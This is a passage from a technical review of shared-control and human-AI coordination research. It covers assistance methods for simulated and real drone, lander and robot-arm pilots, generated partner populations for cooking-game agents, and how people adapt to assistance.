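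The clones had landed in only 0.3% of games with this assistant. It kept them in the air, but unlike people, they could not use that help to land. As in the cooking game, a fixed model of a person poorly predicted how well people would do once they had practised with the assistant.

The benefit was smaller in the simulated quadrotor task. Of 16 people, 7 reached the target significantly more often with the assistant and 11 crashed significantly less often. The assistant often overrode their commands in order to level the drone, and more flights ran out of time.

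### Limiting the number of interventions

Schaff and Walter set a required level of safety and minimise the assistant's interference. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, instead limit interference and maximise the score. They count an intervention whenever the executed action differs from the pilot's, and they try three kinds of limit.

With a budget, the assistant can intervene only a fixed number of times per game. Its input includes how many interventions remain, and once they run out, the pilot's command always goes through. With a penalty, the assistant can intervene at any time but loses a fixed number of points for each intervention. In a small grid world where stepping into water reduced the score by 10 points, an assistant with a high intervention penalty intervened only when the simulated person was about to step into it. With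 lower penalties, the assistant also steered the person towards the goal.

A suitable penalty depends on the scale of the other rewards, which makes it hard to choose. The third version therefore adjusts the penalty λ during training to approach a chosen intervention rate c:

$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\lambda+\eta\,(I-c)$$

I is 1 if the assistant has just intervened and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, each intervention raises the penalty by 0.009 and each step without one lowers it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when the assistant intervenes in one step out of ten.

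Tan and colleagues compared these limits with the tolerance rule, using simulated pilots in Lunar Lander and a noisy pilot in *Super Mario Bros.* The fixed penalty usually gave the highest score for a given rate of intervention. In *Super Mario Bros.* it came close to the best possible score while intervening in 21% of steps. The budget did very badly with the laggy pilot, whose longer games used it up. The self-adjusting penalty also did well, but it could not keep the intervention rate low for a user who wanted very little help.

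The experiments included no human participants, so it remains an assumption that fewer interventions mean a better experience. Counting interventions also gives each one equal weight. One abrupt reversal may bother a pilot more than twenty slight changes, and an assistant that learns to intervene only in emergencies will tend to do so abruptly.

### Rewarding the pilot's influence

An assistant can cut crashes by taking over, which defeats the purpose of sharing control. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, instead add a bonus for keeping the pilot able to affect what happens. They base it on empowerment, a measure of how strongly a sequence of actions A determines the state S_T at the end of it:

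$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(A\mid s)} I(A;S_T\mid s)$$

I is the mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the final state from the actions. Empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits if a pilot can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes, and zero if every action leads to the same crash.

Empowerment is appealing because the assistant can calculate it without knowing the pilot's goal. Du and colleagues simulated a person boxed in by four heavy blocks, with an assistant that could move them. An assistant that inferred the goal from a short, correct list freed the person every time, and the person reached the goal in 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from the list, the success rate fell to 55%, because the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. With the empowerment assistant, the person succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps. Inferring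 the goal is therefore better when the list is short and correct, but empowerment is safer when the list may be wrong.

Empowerment takes too long to compute exactly for continuous flight. In Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues used a rough substitute, in which the software tries ten random action sequences from the current state and measures how widely the final positions vary. The assistant received this bonus in addition to its reward for landing between the flags. The table shows the percentage of successful landings.

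| Simulated pilot | Alone | Assistant without bonus | Assistant with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Laggy | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sensor | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

For the noisy pilot, the ordinary assistant was slightly worse than no assistant, and the bonus made a large difference.

The researchers then pretrained both assistants with the laggy pilot and fine-tuned them while 20 people played 50 games with each. People landed 17% of the time without the bonus and 33% with it (p < 0.0001). The assistant with the bonus flew more slowly and steadily, although nobody had programmed it to. Participants rated their control higher on average with this assistant, but the difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for asking several questions. Giving the bonus too much weight brought back the problem of the assistant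 hovering and preventing the pilot from landing, because a spacecraft can still reach far more places from mid-air than from the ground.

### Learning from experts instead of pilots

All the methods so far need at least a crude pilot during training. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *To the Noise and Back* by using a diffusion model, the kind of network best known for generating images. A diffusion model learns to recover examples from copies with random noise added. Here the examples are an expert's actions, with all information about the expert's goal removed. The network learns what competent flying looks like in each state, across many possible goals.

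In use, the software treats the pilot's command as a noisy version of a competent one. It adds some further noise and then runs the network to remove it:

$$\tilde a=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\;a_h+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon$$

The term a_h is the pilot's command, ε is random noise, and the factor ᾱ_k shrinks as the number of noise steps k grows. A little noise leaves most of the command intact, and the network changes it to a similar action that an expert might take. As the noise increases, less of the command remains, until almost none is left and the network flies like an expert whose goal may differ from the pilot's. The forward diffusion ratio sets the amount of noise, from 0, which leaves the pilot's command unchanged, to 1, which removes the pilot's influence. With 50 possible steps and a ratio of 0.4, the software adds 20 steps of noise and then removes them.

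At that ratio, the landing rate in Lunar Lander rose from 21% to 68% for a noisy pilot and from 21% to 75% for a laggy one. As the ratio increased, success peaked and then fell as the assistant began to ignore where the pilot wanted to go. The best setting depends on the pilot, so a designer may still need simulated pilots to choose it.

In the landing game, 17 people landed in 1.8% of attempts alone and 32% with the assistant, but they still crashed in 61% of assisted attempts. On a real robot arm, 14 people placed a ring on one of two posts in 89% of attempts without assistance and in every attempt with it, and they needed about a third less time with assistance. The arm task left little room to improve the success rate.

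The method needs no pilot model or reward once the demonstrations exist, but someone must first produce them. For Lunar Lander, the researchers trained an expert by reinforcement learning for 3 million steps, with a reward and a visible goal, and recorded 10 million of its steps. The pilot's goal must also appear in the demonstrations. Removing noise step by step takes time, which is a serious drawback when delay can destabilise the pilot's control. *FlashBack* (2025) describes the usual process as too slow for real-time shared control and trains a second network to remove the noise in a single step.

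McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, criticise constant correction, because the amount of help a pilot needs changes from moment to moment. Their software produces a diffusion-based alternative to each command but uses it only if it is better for every possible goal g:

$$Q^{e}(s,a_{\text{assistant}}\mid g)\;\ge\;Q^{e}(s,a_{\text{pilot}}\mid g)\quad\text{for all } g$$

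Suppose there are two landing sites. The pilot's command is worth 5 if the pilot wants the left site and 1 if the pilot wants the right, while the assistant's command is worth 4 and 6 respectively. The assistant lets the pilot's command through because the pilot may want the left site, in which case the pilot's command is better. If the pilot's command would flip the spacecraft over and is worth −20 for either site, the assistant replaces it. This rule has no tolerance or penalty to set.

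Eight people played the game in all three conditions:

| Condition | Landed at the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0% |
| Constant diffusion assistance | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% |
| Intervening only when better for every goal | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

People preferred the selective version, which also outperformed the intervention penalty of Tan and colleagues with simulated pilots (83% against 58% for the noisy pilot and 96% against 76% for the laggy one, when both used the same type of network). However, the selective version allowed more crashes than constant assistance. In a task that required moving a simulated arm to precise targets, an expert pilot hit 18.8 targets a minute alone and none with constant assistance.

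The method trains without a pilot model, but the values Q^e are calculated as if an expert takes over after the current action. A command can therefore look acceptable because an expert could recover from its consequences, even if the actual pilot could not.

| Method | Pilot needed in training | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Closest acceptable action | Yes, although pretraining can do without one | A short list of actions and a signal of success |
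| Smallest correction | Yes | A measure of safe flying |
| Budget or penalty | Yes | A task reward |
| Empowerment bonus | Yes, in the flight experiments | A simulator for trying out random actions |
| Diffusion | No | Expert demonstrations that cover what pilots may want |
| Intervening only when better for every goal | No | Expert demonstrations, the expert's action values and a range of possible goals |

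### A pilot model from five minutes of recordings

Expert demonstrations are hard to get for the tasks where people need help. Sha and colleagues argue that someone who already has a competent automatic controller may not need shared control. In 2026 they went back to simulated pilots and built one from less than five minutes of recordings, for a robot arm that threads nuts, meshes gears and inserts pegs.

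Their pilot is a nearest-neighbour model. It finds recorded commands close to the current one, picks one at random, favouring the closest, and replays the short run of commands that followed. It also adds occasional smooth disturbances to expose the assistant to behaviour missing from the recordings. In unfamiliar situations, a neural-network clone has to extrapolate, while this model keeps returning to commands a person actually gave. The assistant learns corrections to the pilot's commands, much like Schaff and Walter's.

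On a measure of progress through a simulated nut-threading task, the nearest-neighbour pilot scored 0.16 alone and 0.81 with the assistant. An assistant trained with a neural-network pilot cloned from similarly brief recordings scored between 0 and 0.02 with every pilot, well below most pilots' unaided scores. Even when it learned from expert demonstrations, a diffusion assistant scored at most 0.34, and it reduced the expert pilot's score from 0.61 to 0.28.

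The new assistant also helped laggy, noisy and expert pilots that were not used in its training, raising their nut-threading scores to between 0.65 and 0.74. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the assistant works with unfamiliar pilots, because Sha and colleagues built the expert from 2,000 successful runs generated with this same assistant, then made the laggy and noisy pilots by corrupting the expert. In peg insertion, where these pilots already scored above 0.9 alone, the assistant slightly lowered the scores of the laggy and expert pilots.

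The study with people avoids this problem. Twelve novices meshed gears and inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. The assistant raised success rates in all three tasks, by up to 30% in nut threading, and participants reported lower workload. In gear meshing, the novices also succeeded more often and worked faster with this assistant than with the clone-trained one, and felt that it followed their intentions better.

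## Training against a varied population of partners

An assistant that trains with one simulated pilot may come to depend on that pilot's habits. Schaff and Walter reduced this risk by switching between simulated pilots cloned from several people. Backman, Kulić and Chung wrote a program that generates simulated pilots, and gave their drone-landing assistant a new one after every simulated landing.

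### Four settings for a simulated pilot

Four numbers between 0 and 1 describe each pilot. The program draws them independently, with every value equally likely.

| Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Conformance | How strongly the pilot revises its aim to follow the assistant |
| Proficiency | How quickly the pilot corrects its estimate of where the platform is |
| Aggressiveness | How sharply the pilot moves the sticks |
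| Speed | How far the pilot pushes the sticks, and so how fast it tries to fly |

The simulated pilot misjudges depth, as people do, so it starts with an imprecise estimate Ĝ of the platform's position and revises it during the flight:

$$\hat G_{i+1}=\hat G_i+\text{conformance}\times\frac{a_a-a_h}{K_1}+\text{proficiency}\times\frac{G-\hat G_i}{K_2}$$

G is the platform's true position, a_a and a_h are the last commands from the assistant and the pilot, and K₁ and K₂ are scaling constants. Suppose a pilot's estimate is one metre short, proficiency and conformance are both 0.5, and both constants are set to 10 for illustration. Proficiency removes 5% of the remaining error at each update, which leaves 36 centimetres after 20 updates. If the assistant also keeps commanding 0.4 metres per second more forward speed than the pilot, conformance moves the estimate forward by another 2 centimetres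 at each update, and the error after 20 updates is about 10 centimetres. An assistant heading for the wrong platform would move the estimate in the wrong direction just as strongly.

From its estimate, the pilot works out a desired velocity V, which is higher for pilots with a higher speed setting. The stick position J takes time to catch up:

$$J_{t+1}=J_t+\text{gain}\times(V_t-J_t)$$

The gain is proportional to aggressiveness. In four cycles, or 0.8 seconds, the stick covers 94% of the distance with a gain of 0.5 and 34% with a gain of 0.1.

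The pilot also reacts when the drone doesn't do what it asked. The program keeps a running total of the disagreement between the two commands:

$$I_{t+1}=I_t+(1-\text{conformance})\times(a_h-a_a)$$

The total fades over time, and the program adds a fraction of it to the stick command. Suppose again that the pilot commands 0.6 metres per second to the right and the assistant 0.2 to the left. A pilot with zero conformance adds the whole difference of 0.8 to the total in each cycle and soon pushes harder to the right. A pilot with a conformance of 0.75 adds 0.2 in each cycle, and one with a conformance of 1 adds nothing, so it never pushes back.

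Random choices add further variety. Some pilots fly straight to the platform and others move along one axis at a time, and they may pause or change altitude on the way. The program can replay the same pilot with a different assistant, which makes comparisons between assistants fairer.

An earlier version of the simulated pilot had only conformance and proficiency, and it did not react to being disturbed. Backman and colleagues trained one assistant with this version and another with the fuller model, then tested both on 1,000 simulated landings. The assistant trained with the fuller model succeeded 96.4% of the time, and the other 81.6%. The test pilots came from the fuller model, which favoured the assistant trained with it. Still, the researchers found that most of the extra failures were landings slightly off the platform, which they attributed to the earlier pilots' lack of reaction.

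### Rewards, averaging and a critic that knows the goal

The drone flies at the average of the two commands, so to achieve a velocity v, the assistant has to command 2v − a_h, where a_h is the pilot's command. If the pilot pushes forward at 0.5 metres per second and the drone should stop, the assistant must command 0.5 metres per second backwards. The reward penalises such strong opposition.

| Reward term | Weight |
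|---|---|
| Difference between the two commands, at every step | −0.375 per metre per second |
| Distance from the intended platform on landing | −12 per metre |
| All four legs on a platform | +5 if so, −5 if not |
| Square of horizontal speed near the ground | up to −40 |
| Square of vertical speed near the ground | up to −3.5 |

The penalty for stopping the drone in this example is 0.375 points per step, or almost 2 points a second. Stopping is still worthwhile if it prevents a landing a metre off target, which loses 12 points, plus another 10 if the legs miss the platform. The speed penalties start at a threshold height and grow as the drone descends, so the assistant learns to slow down gradually.

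The researchers retrained the assistant four times, each time leaving out one of the last four terms. Without the distance term, it landed the less proficient pilots' drones on the wrong platforms, because landing on any platform earned the safety reward. Without the safety reward, it brought the drone close to the platform but often failed to land it squarely. Removing either speed penalty led to fast, unsafe landings in roughly the right place. They trained only one assistant per variant, so small differences between variants are weak evidence.

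Training uses two kinds of network, an actor that chooses commands and a critic that estimates their value Q so that the actor can improve. Only the actor flies the drone, so the critic can use information that will not be available in flight. Backman and colleagues gave the critic the pilot's true goal.

Suppose that moving left is worth 10 if the pilot wants the left platform and −10 if the pilot wants the right one. A critic that isn't given the goal receives both results for what looks like the same situation, and must infer from the commands which platform each pilot wanted. If the critic is given the goal, it can learn the two values separately. The actor still has to infer the goal from the pilot's commands, but it gets much clearer feedback on its guesses. Without the goal, training ended with 55% of landings correct and safe. Versions whose critic had the goal reached that level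 in the first 22% of training. In a later simulated test, the average landing error was 5.3 centimetres when the critic had been given the goal and 10.9 centimetres when it hadn't.

### What happened when people flew

Before involving volunteers, the researchers let simulated pilots fly the real drone with the assistant. They landed successfully in 49 of 50 attempts.

Each of the 28 participants then made ten assisted and ten unassisted landings. Half began with the assistant and half without it. A successful landing had to end at rest on the right platform, with a horizontal speed below 0.2 metres per second and a vertical speed below 0.6. Without the assistant, the average success rate was 51.4%, and individual rates ranged from 10% to 80%. With the assistant, the average was 98.2%, nobody fell below 90%, and previous flying experience no longer predicted success. Assisted landings also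 took about a third less time.

On the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, people reported significantly less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration with the assistant, and felt that they performed better. Only physical demand showed no significant difference. In written comments, 29% praised the assistant's subtlety, while 21% disliked not knowing what it was trying to do. Some also wanted to keep control of the final descent.

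The study provides strong evidence that an assistant can learn from simulated pilots alone and then help real ones. The evidence that training on varied pilots helps is weaker, because nobody flew with an assistant trained on a single pilot. The participants did at least differ in the ways the simulation assumed. Without assistance, their average command ranged from 0.09 to 0.44 metres per second and their average acceleration from 0.25 to 1.17 metres per second squared.

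The researchers also compared their assistant with those of Javdani and Reddy, pairing each with all three groups' simulated pilots.

| Assistant | Average landing error | Average change to the pilot's command | Time and distance score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backman and colleagues | 0.08 m | 0.22 m/s | 6.64 |
| Reddy and colleagues | 0.33 m | 0.57 m/s | 22.01 |
| Javdani and colleagues | 0.40 m | 0.41 m/s | 3.20 |

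The new assistant landed most accurately with every type of pilot, including the two not used in its training, though no people took part in this comparison. The table is less reliable as a ranking of methods. Javdani's method came from robot arms and does not account for a drone's momentum, so it overshot even though it was given the locations of all the platforms. Reddy's method chose from a fixed list of 27 actions. It failed to learn when the platforms moved between flights, so the researchers trained it only on the test layout. The new assistant changed the pilot's commands least, partly because averaging halves every disagreement before it reaches the drone.

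### Adding rotation, photographs and signals

In the landing study, the drone always faced the same way. *From Novice to Skilled* (Backman, Kulić and Chung, 2023) let people rotate it and gave them missions that combined landing with photographing platforms, so the assistant had to infer the task as well as the platform. The assistant could also switch on red and green lights on the drone.

The assistant learned which light signals helped, and when to use them, from the simulated pilots' reactions rather than from programmed rules. A pilot who saw red for long enough eased off the sticks, and one who saw green took the photograph or began to descend. Some pilots ignored the lights, and others refused to continue without a green one. Any pilot who responded to the lights could lose patience if there were too many signals.

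Twenty-nine people flew the same six missions under three conditions: with the assistant alone, with its lights visible, and with a HoloLens headset that drew the drone's position and heading on the floor. Ten of them returned the following week to fly without help.

| Condition | Successful landings | Successful photographs | Photograph time per metre of initial distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 96.0% | 96.6% | 11.1 s |
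| Assistant and lights | 96.6% | 96.1% | 8.9 s |
| Assistant and headset | 94.3% | 96.1% | 12.1 s |
| No assistant | 16.7% | 54.3% | 11.4 s |

The unassisted figures come from a small group who chose to return, but their earlier practice should have helped them, and a gap of almost 80 points in landing success is too large to dismiss. Participants hadn't learned in advance what the lights meant, yet with the lights they photographed platforms about a fifth faster and reported less mental demand and effort. They also ranked the lights above the headset, which some found heavy or uncomfortable.

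Backman and colleagues saw people deal with rotation in four ways when using the new controls. Some first turned the drone to face the same way as themselves, some pointed it at the target, some steered it like a car, and some left its heading alone and tried to work out the right stick movements. The simulated pilots used in training lacked some of these strategies, but success remained high.

On the way to the platform, though, people often lost track of which way the drone was facing and flew it in the wrong direction before the assistant could infer where they wanted to go. The automatic safety system intervened 119 times in the three assisted conditions, compared with once in the entire earlier study. The earlier study counted such interventions as failures, but the later study's definition of success doesn't mention them, so the 96% success rate may include flights that the safety system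 rescued.

### Fictitious co-play

A designer has to think of every setting in a hand-written pilot model, but researchers studying cooperative games have looked for ways to generate partners automatically. Their aim is zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner without practising together first.

Strouse used a simple recipe called fictitious co-play. The software trains 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point. It saves three copies of each: one before training, one when the agent reaches half its final score, and one at the end. This produces 96 partners. The software then stops these partners from learning and trains a new agent as the best response to the whole group:

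$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}J(\pi,\pi_k)$$

J is the expected score of the new agent π with partner π_k. Agents that train separately settle on different conventions, such as passing on the left or on the right, and the early copies behave like less skilled players. Because the partners can't adapt, the new agent has to adapt to them. Its memory lets it use a partner's earlier moves to decide how to respond.

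In the cooking game, the early copies mattered most. The agent and a held-out human clone delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 when Strouse trained the agent without the early copies. Adding networks of different designs brought no further improvement.

In the human test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in an ordinary population, or with a human clone (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred the new agent as a partner. It got stuck less often and, like the human players, used both cooking pots almost equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

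The 2019 study did not test fictitious co-play, so its finding that training with a human clone worked best may not conflict with this result. Strouse also had fewer recordings for building clones, with five games per kitchen to divide between the training clone and the held-out one, compared with about 16 in the earlier work. The experiment shows that simulation alone can produce useful partners, but not whether a larger set of human recordings would produce better ones.

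### Partners with hidden preferences

Every partner in fictitious co-play tries to earn points, even if some are bad at it, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen where players can make onion soup or tomato soup. The tomatoes are further away, so all the self-play partners learned to make onion soup. An agent trained with them kept adding onions to pots in which its partner had started tomato soup, which ruined the order.

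Their method, hidden-utility self-play, gives each training partner a private reward:

$$R_w=w_1\phi_1+w_2\phi_2+\dots+w_m\phi_m$$

Each φ records whether a particular event has just happened, such as someone picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The weights w say how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. Training then works as follows:

1. Draw a random set of weights.
2. Train two agents together. One maximises the private reward and becomes the biased partner. The other maximises the game score.
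3. Repeat this for many sets of weights, count how often each biased partner causes each event, and keep the partners whose counts differ most.
4. Add ordinary score-seeking partners, so that they make up half of the pool.
5. Train the final agent with partners drawn from this pool of 36.

Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, there is a private reward that can produce it. The proof allows any reward, but the practical method only builds rewards from a list of events that the designer has written. The proof also excludes partners who change their behaviour in response to the agent.

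The new agent scored 278 with a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, while agents trained by three other population methods scored between 16 and 23. It did about as well with clones of human players as the best of the other methods in two kitchens, and slightly better in a third. The researchers argue that these clones capture only a narrow part of human play.

Sixty volunteers then tried the agents, with a separate group for each of five kitchens. They first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then played for points. They clearly preferred the agent trained with biased partners. Its scoring advantage depended on how many sensible strategies the kitchen allowed. In two simple kitchens, all the agents scored about the same. In a kitchen with three pots and several recipes, teams with this agent scored 383, against 317 to 324 for the others, partly because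 the other agents tended to ignore the middle pot. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, only this agent correctly added tomatoes to a tomato soup its partner had begun.

A similar list of events could describe pilots. Simulated pilots might earn private points for staying high until the last moment, approaching from a particular side or keeping well away from people on the ground. An assistant trained only with pilots who want the quickest landing might treat all these behaviors as mistakes.

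### Generating partners from recordings

Even a large pool contains a limited number of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a model that can produce new ones. Its method, GAMMA, starts with recorded games between people, between simulated agents, or both.

One network, the encoder, compresses a player's behaviour in a game into a short list of numbers, z, which represents that player's style. Another, the decoder, receives z and the game so far and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises

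$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t\mid z,\text{history})\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\text{game})\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The first part rewards accurate predictions. The KL term measures how far the encoder's output q is from a standard normal distribution, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The penalty keeps the styles close together, so that a point between two recorded styles is likely to produce sensible behaviour too. To train the assistant, the software draws a new z before each game and lets the decoder play the partner. The assistant learns by reinforcement learning, not by imitating the recordings.

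A generated partner that keeps one style for a whole game can keep passing on the same side. If half the recorded players pass on the left and half on the right, an ordinary clone that uses only the current situation may choose again at each step and switch back and forth between the two.

When human recordings are scarce, the model can first learn from simulated players. The software then encodes the few human games and draws most training partners from the region where the styles of those games lie.

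Liang and colleagues tested the agents with people and found that GAMMA improved on earlier methods, whether it learned from simulated or human games. It did so even when it used the same simulated population as the method it was compared with. Contrary to Strouse's result, human data worked very well, especially in a new and more complex kitchen.

Other tests of GAMMA have been less favourable. *CooT* (2025) studies in-context adaptation, in which a network adjusts to a partner by reading a record of their recent play, without further training. For comparison, it pairs GAMMA agents with a different set of test partners and reports average scores of 29.8 in one kitchen and 9.6 in another. If each soup earned the usual 20 points, that is about one and a half soups per game in the first kitchen and half a soup in the second. Training with a generated population can evidently still leave an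 agent unprepared for some partners.

One response is to search for the partners that an agent handles worst and train with those. An unrestricted search tends to find saboteurs that block the agent or cooperate only with partners that give a secret signal. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) therefore limits the search to styles that an already trained generative model can produce. The search can choose a z that produces a difficult partner, but it can't change the model to create one that deliberately fails.

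### Identifying the partner during the game

An agent trained with many partners still has to work out which kind it is working with. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, a method that makes this an explicit step. TALENTS learns styles much as GAMMA does, then sorts them into a few groups. During training, the agent is told which group its partner comes from and learns a suitable response to each group.

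With a new partner, the agent gives every group a weight and uses the response for the group with the highest one. After each action by the partner, it updates the weights:

$$\tilde w_c\propto w_c\,p(a\mid z_c)^{\eta},\qquad w_c\leftarrow(1-s)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{s}{K}$$

Weight shifts toward groups that better predicted the action a, and η controls how quickly. If η is 1, this part of the update is Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of a pilot choosing between two platforms. The update then spreads a little weight, set by the switching rate s, equally among all K groups in case the partner changes strategy.

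Suppose there are two strategies, and each action is three times as likely under the one the partner is using as under the other. After 100 actions with one strategy, the partner switches. Without sharing, the agent needs about 100 more actions before the new strategy has the higher weight. With sharing at a switching rate of 2%, it needs four. In simulated games where the partner changed halfway through, the version without sharing failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

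In the human study, 119 people played four-minute games with TALENTS, GAMMA and an agent trained directly with the simulated population. The researchers slowed all the agents to human speed, because people took three or four actions in the time an agent could take ten. TALENTS achieved significantly higher team scores than both other agents, and people rated its teamwork and trustworthiness above those of the directly trained agent. TALENTS was trained without human data, so these results suggest that the simulated partners' styles overlapped with those of real players.

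*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* also states that its agent can only recognise strategies similar to those in its training data. When a partner uses any other strategy, the agent uses its response for the known group that fits best.

### How much variety is enough

Adding partners does not necessarily add useful variety. When Yu and colleagues skipped the step that removes near-duplicates, their pool grew from 36 to 54 partners, but the agent's performance clearly fell in two of the three kitchens.

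One possible reason is that the training objective averages scores across partners. Suppose a pool has 30 partners who pass on the left and six who pass on the right. A policy that always expects a left pass scores 10 with the first group and 0 with the second, for an average of 8.3. A more flexible policy that scores 7 with everyone has a lower average, so training favours the rigid one. If real people divide equally between left and right, the rigid policy averages only 5 with them.

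In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) found that the partners produced by self-play and fictitious co-play in their cooking task mostly fetched onions. Agents trained with those partners almost never needed to fetch onions themselves, and they scored nothing when they met a partner who left that job to them.

PopGen tries to fill such gaps by asking a language model to describe different ways of playing, such as concentrating on onions or on serving, and to write a program for each. Another model watches the resulting games to check that each program behaves as described. In the cooking game, agents trained with only one or two of these behaviours failed completely with at least one test partner. Adding a third greatly improved the worst result, a fourth raised the average score by 34%, and further behaviours added little. Four may be enough for a small kitchen, but a flight task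 with wind, several goals and different levels of skill probably needs more.

PopGen had the highest average score in all four games tested, but in two of them, including the cooking game, its lead over the best alternative was within the variation between runs. With the most difficult cooking partner, it averaged 31 with a standard deviation of 45, so some training runs still went badly. All the test partners were programs, and Teiletche and colleagues say that they still need a human study to confirm the benefit.

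Too much variety can also harm training. Nonsensical partners may teach an agent to compensate for behaviour that no person shows. Very weak partners can use up training time, because the team earns too few points for the agent to learn anything. This seems to have happened to TALENTS in a kitchen where neither cook could make soup alone. With fictitious co-play partners it scored 34, compared with 56 for the directly trained agent. The software made the problem worse by choosing difficult partners more often, since these included the ones too weak for the agent to learn from.

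Unskilled partners can still be useful. The untrained agents in fictitious co-play don't play like people, but practising with them prepared the final agent for human players who often stood still. An unrealistic simulated pilot may therefore be worth keeping, and a designer can check by removing it from training and testing whether the assistant gets worse with people.

Some recent methods vary the surroundings as well as the partners. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) trains an agent in automatically selected situations. In a test with 20 people, the agent beat the alternatives in four of five unfamiliar kitchens, but not in the hardest one. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains partners across many computer-generated kitchens before training the final agent with them, and reports the best results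 among the methods it compares. The drone researchers had already varied the number and positions of the platforms along with the pilots.

None of these populations, including the simulated drone pilots, included partners who became less careful as they came to trust the assistant. In the first drone study, people aimed less carefully, flew faster and descended more aggressively as their trust grew, and some described themselves as "reckless". Their average landing error rose from 8 centimetres in the earlier assisted landings to 11 centimetres in the last four (p = 0.008), and four of the five failed assisted landings occurred in those last four. Without the assistant, people improved with practice. The training program replaced each simulated pilot after one landing, so the assistant never trained with a pilot who had learned to rely on it.

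## Estimating how far the pilot will adapt

The drone pilots who grew more reckless as their trust increased were responding to the assistant as well as the drone. Aronson and Short (2024) studied this kind of response directly in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, and argue that people treat assistance as part of the machine and learn to operate the two together.

### What assistance does to people's commands

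Twenty-four people used arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into bubbles drifting around a screen. The ball could cross the window in under a second, which made precise control difficult. Each person played three 60-second games. With direct control, the keys alone steered the ball. With assistance, the software averaged the person's command with its own. With guided autonomy, the software did all the steering and used the keys only to infer which bubble the person wanted.

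People popped more bubbles with each increase in assistance (p < 10⁻¹² for every comparison). They also changed direction less, and under guided autonomy they pressed keys for less of the time. After each game they described their strategies, which the researchers sorted into categories. The table shows how many of the 24 people described a strategy in each category.

| Strategy | Direct control | Assistance | Guided autonomy |
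|---|---|---|---|
| Specific tactics, such as moving along diagonals | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Following the robot's lead | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Pressing very little | 0 | 2 | 8 |

These changes make goal inference less reliable. The software in this study, like Javdani's, assumes that people give the commands they would use to reach their goal without help. Suppose the pilot in the earlier two-platform example stops steering carefully and holds the stick to the left. Five cycles of this would raise the calculated probability of the left platform from 50% to over 99%, even though the input is unrelated to the pilot's goal. Random key presses did little harm in the bubble game because every bubble was worth the same, but they could send a drone to the wrong place when only one landing pad is correct.

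In a second study, 30 passers-by used a joystick to lower a robot arm onto one of two cups of sweets. The "assistance" pulled the arm towards three points around the cups, not the cups themselves. People still picked up a cup in 35% of their first four attempts. The researchers then made the task easier for those who had struggled and harder for those who had done well. Across both sets of attempts, people succeeded slightly more often in the later half of each set (p < 0.03). The study had no practice period or unassisted condition, so some of this improvement may have come from getting used to the joystick. Participants' comments are more informative than the success rates. Several people looked for positions where the arm would stay put despite the pull, and one began by moving the joystick just to see how the arm responded. Software that assumes every command has a goal behind it would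 misinterpret that kind of exploratory movement.

### A person who may switch strategy

An assistant could try to predict these changes instead of assuming they won't happen. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) proposed a simple way to do this, the bounded-memory adaptation model. In its example, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door, which lets its sensors see the exit, or so that the robot faces away. If they try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

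The model assumes that the person follows one of a few strategies and remembers only the last few exchanges with the robot. The person uses these exchanges to work out which strategy the robot is following. If the robot's strategy differs from their own, they switch to it with a fixed probability, called their adaptability. Adaptability ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches at the first disagreement.

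The robot doesn't know a new partner's adaptability, so it gives each possible value a probability b and updates these after every disagreement:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\text{adaptability})\;\propto\; b(\text{adaptability})\times\begin{cases}\text{adaptability} & \text{if the person switches}\\ 1-\text{adaptability} & \text{if the person refuses}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are equally likely at first. The person refuses to switch twice and then gives way.

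| | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| After one refusal | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| After two refusals | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |
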